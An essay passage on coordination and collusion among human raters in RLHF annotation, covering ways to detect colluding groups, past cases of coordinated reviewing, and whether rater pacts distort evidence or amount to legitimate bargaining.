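Honest raters' inconsistency makes detection even harder. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people often answer without holding a stable preference, so a rater whose labels contradict each other may be neither lying nor making a mistake. In their analysis of two feedback datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Removing inconsistent raters would also give more influence to a coordinating group whose labels are consistent. If five of 100 raters coordinate and the developer removes 40 inconsistent raters from outside the group, the group's share of the pool rises from 5% to 8.3%.

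One way for a developer to test a suspected group is to give some raters a batch and tell them truthfully that it won't be used for training. Sincere raters have no reason to label it differently, while colluding raters no longer gain from lying. A change in labels is therefore evidence of collusion, but careful colluders would keep misreporting anyway, so unchanged labels are not evidence of sincerity. Until there is better evidence, the developer can limit the damage by treating the group as one rater, as KhudaBukhsh and colleagues did with each group they detected. In their study, copying had shifted the average rating by at least 5.3% on half the items and by up to 17.9%. The correction cut these figures to 0.7% and 2.9%.

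### Coordination outside the laboratory

The product raters coordinated to save effort, but other people have coordinated to change a result. Song and colleagues recount that in 2004 Amazon's Canadian site accidentally revealed the identities of thousands of book reviewers, and that many anonymous reviews turned out to come from the authors' friends and relatives or from competitors. They also cite two 2016 studies that found that a large proportion of workers on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk communicate and collaborate through online forums to earn more.

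None of these cases involved paid preference annotation for a language model, but they show that genuine participants sometimes coordinate and that workers who appear isolated may be in regular contact. Developers have even given raters places to talk. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* mentions that OpenAI's researchers answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room in 2022, and that Anthropic kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases. Discussing hard cases is not the same as agreeing to misreport, but raters who share a channel no longer have to search for one another.

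### Distortion or bargaining

Whether a developer should prevent raters from coordinating depends on the raters' role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise authority over the system on behalf of a wider population. Coyne doesn't discuss coordination, but the answer to whether it should be prevented is different for each role.

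If raters are meant to apply the designers' judgment, those who agree to misreport are failing to do their job, and the designers can overrule their labels without wronging anyone. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's 2022 project, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They generally screened out applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

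Raters who supply evidence should label independently. Suppose three people judge whether a claim about medication is accurate, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If two of them always copy the third, the majority is right only 70% of the time. When the evidence concerns what a community prefers, false labels distort it as false answers distort a poll.

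The case for pacts between raters is strongest when the raters have authority. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature", and legislators trade votes. Trading lets a minority act on strong feelings that comparisons don't record, and some of the trades described earlier raised total welfare.

The objection is that raters' authority doesn't belong to them personally. On Coyne's account, it comes from their selection as a random or representative sample and from the developer's consent to be bound by them. A pact gives its members more say over what they care about than the sample was meant to give them, and it may harm raters outside it or users who had no vote. Legislators also answer to voters for their bargains, whereas raters' pacts are usually secret.

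Secrecy seems to me the wrong thing to tolerate, and bargaining the wrong thing to forbid, on questions where raters really do have authority.

Coyne recommends a separate feedback process for each kind of question, and a developer could set different rules on coordination for each. Raters who judge factual accuracy or offensiveness supply evidence, so they should work independently. Coyne favours giving raters authority over whether a model should take sides in a political controversy. The developer could let a representative group deliberate openly on that question, ask its members how strongly they feel, and record any bargain they reach. Members would then have less need to express strong feelings through false labels, and people disadvantaged by a bargain could see it and object.
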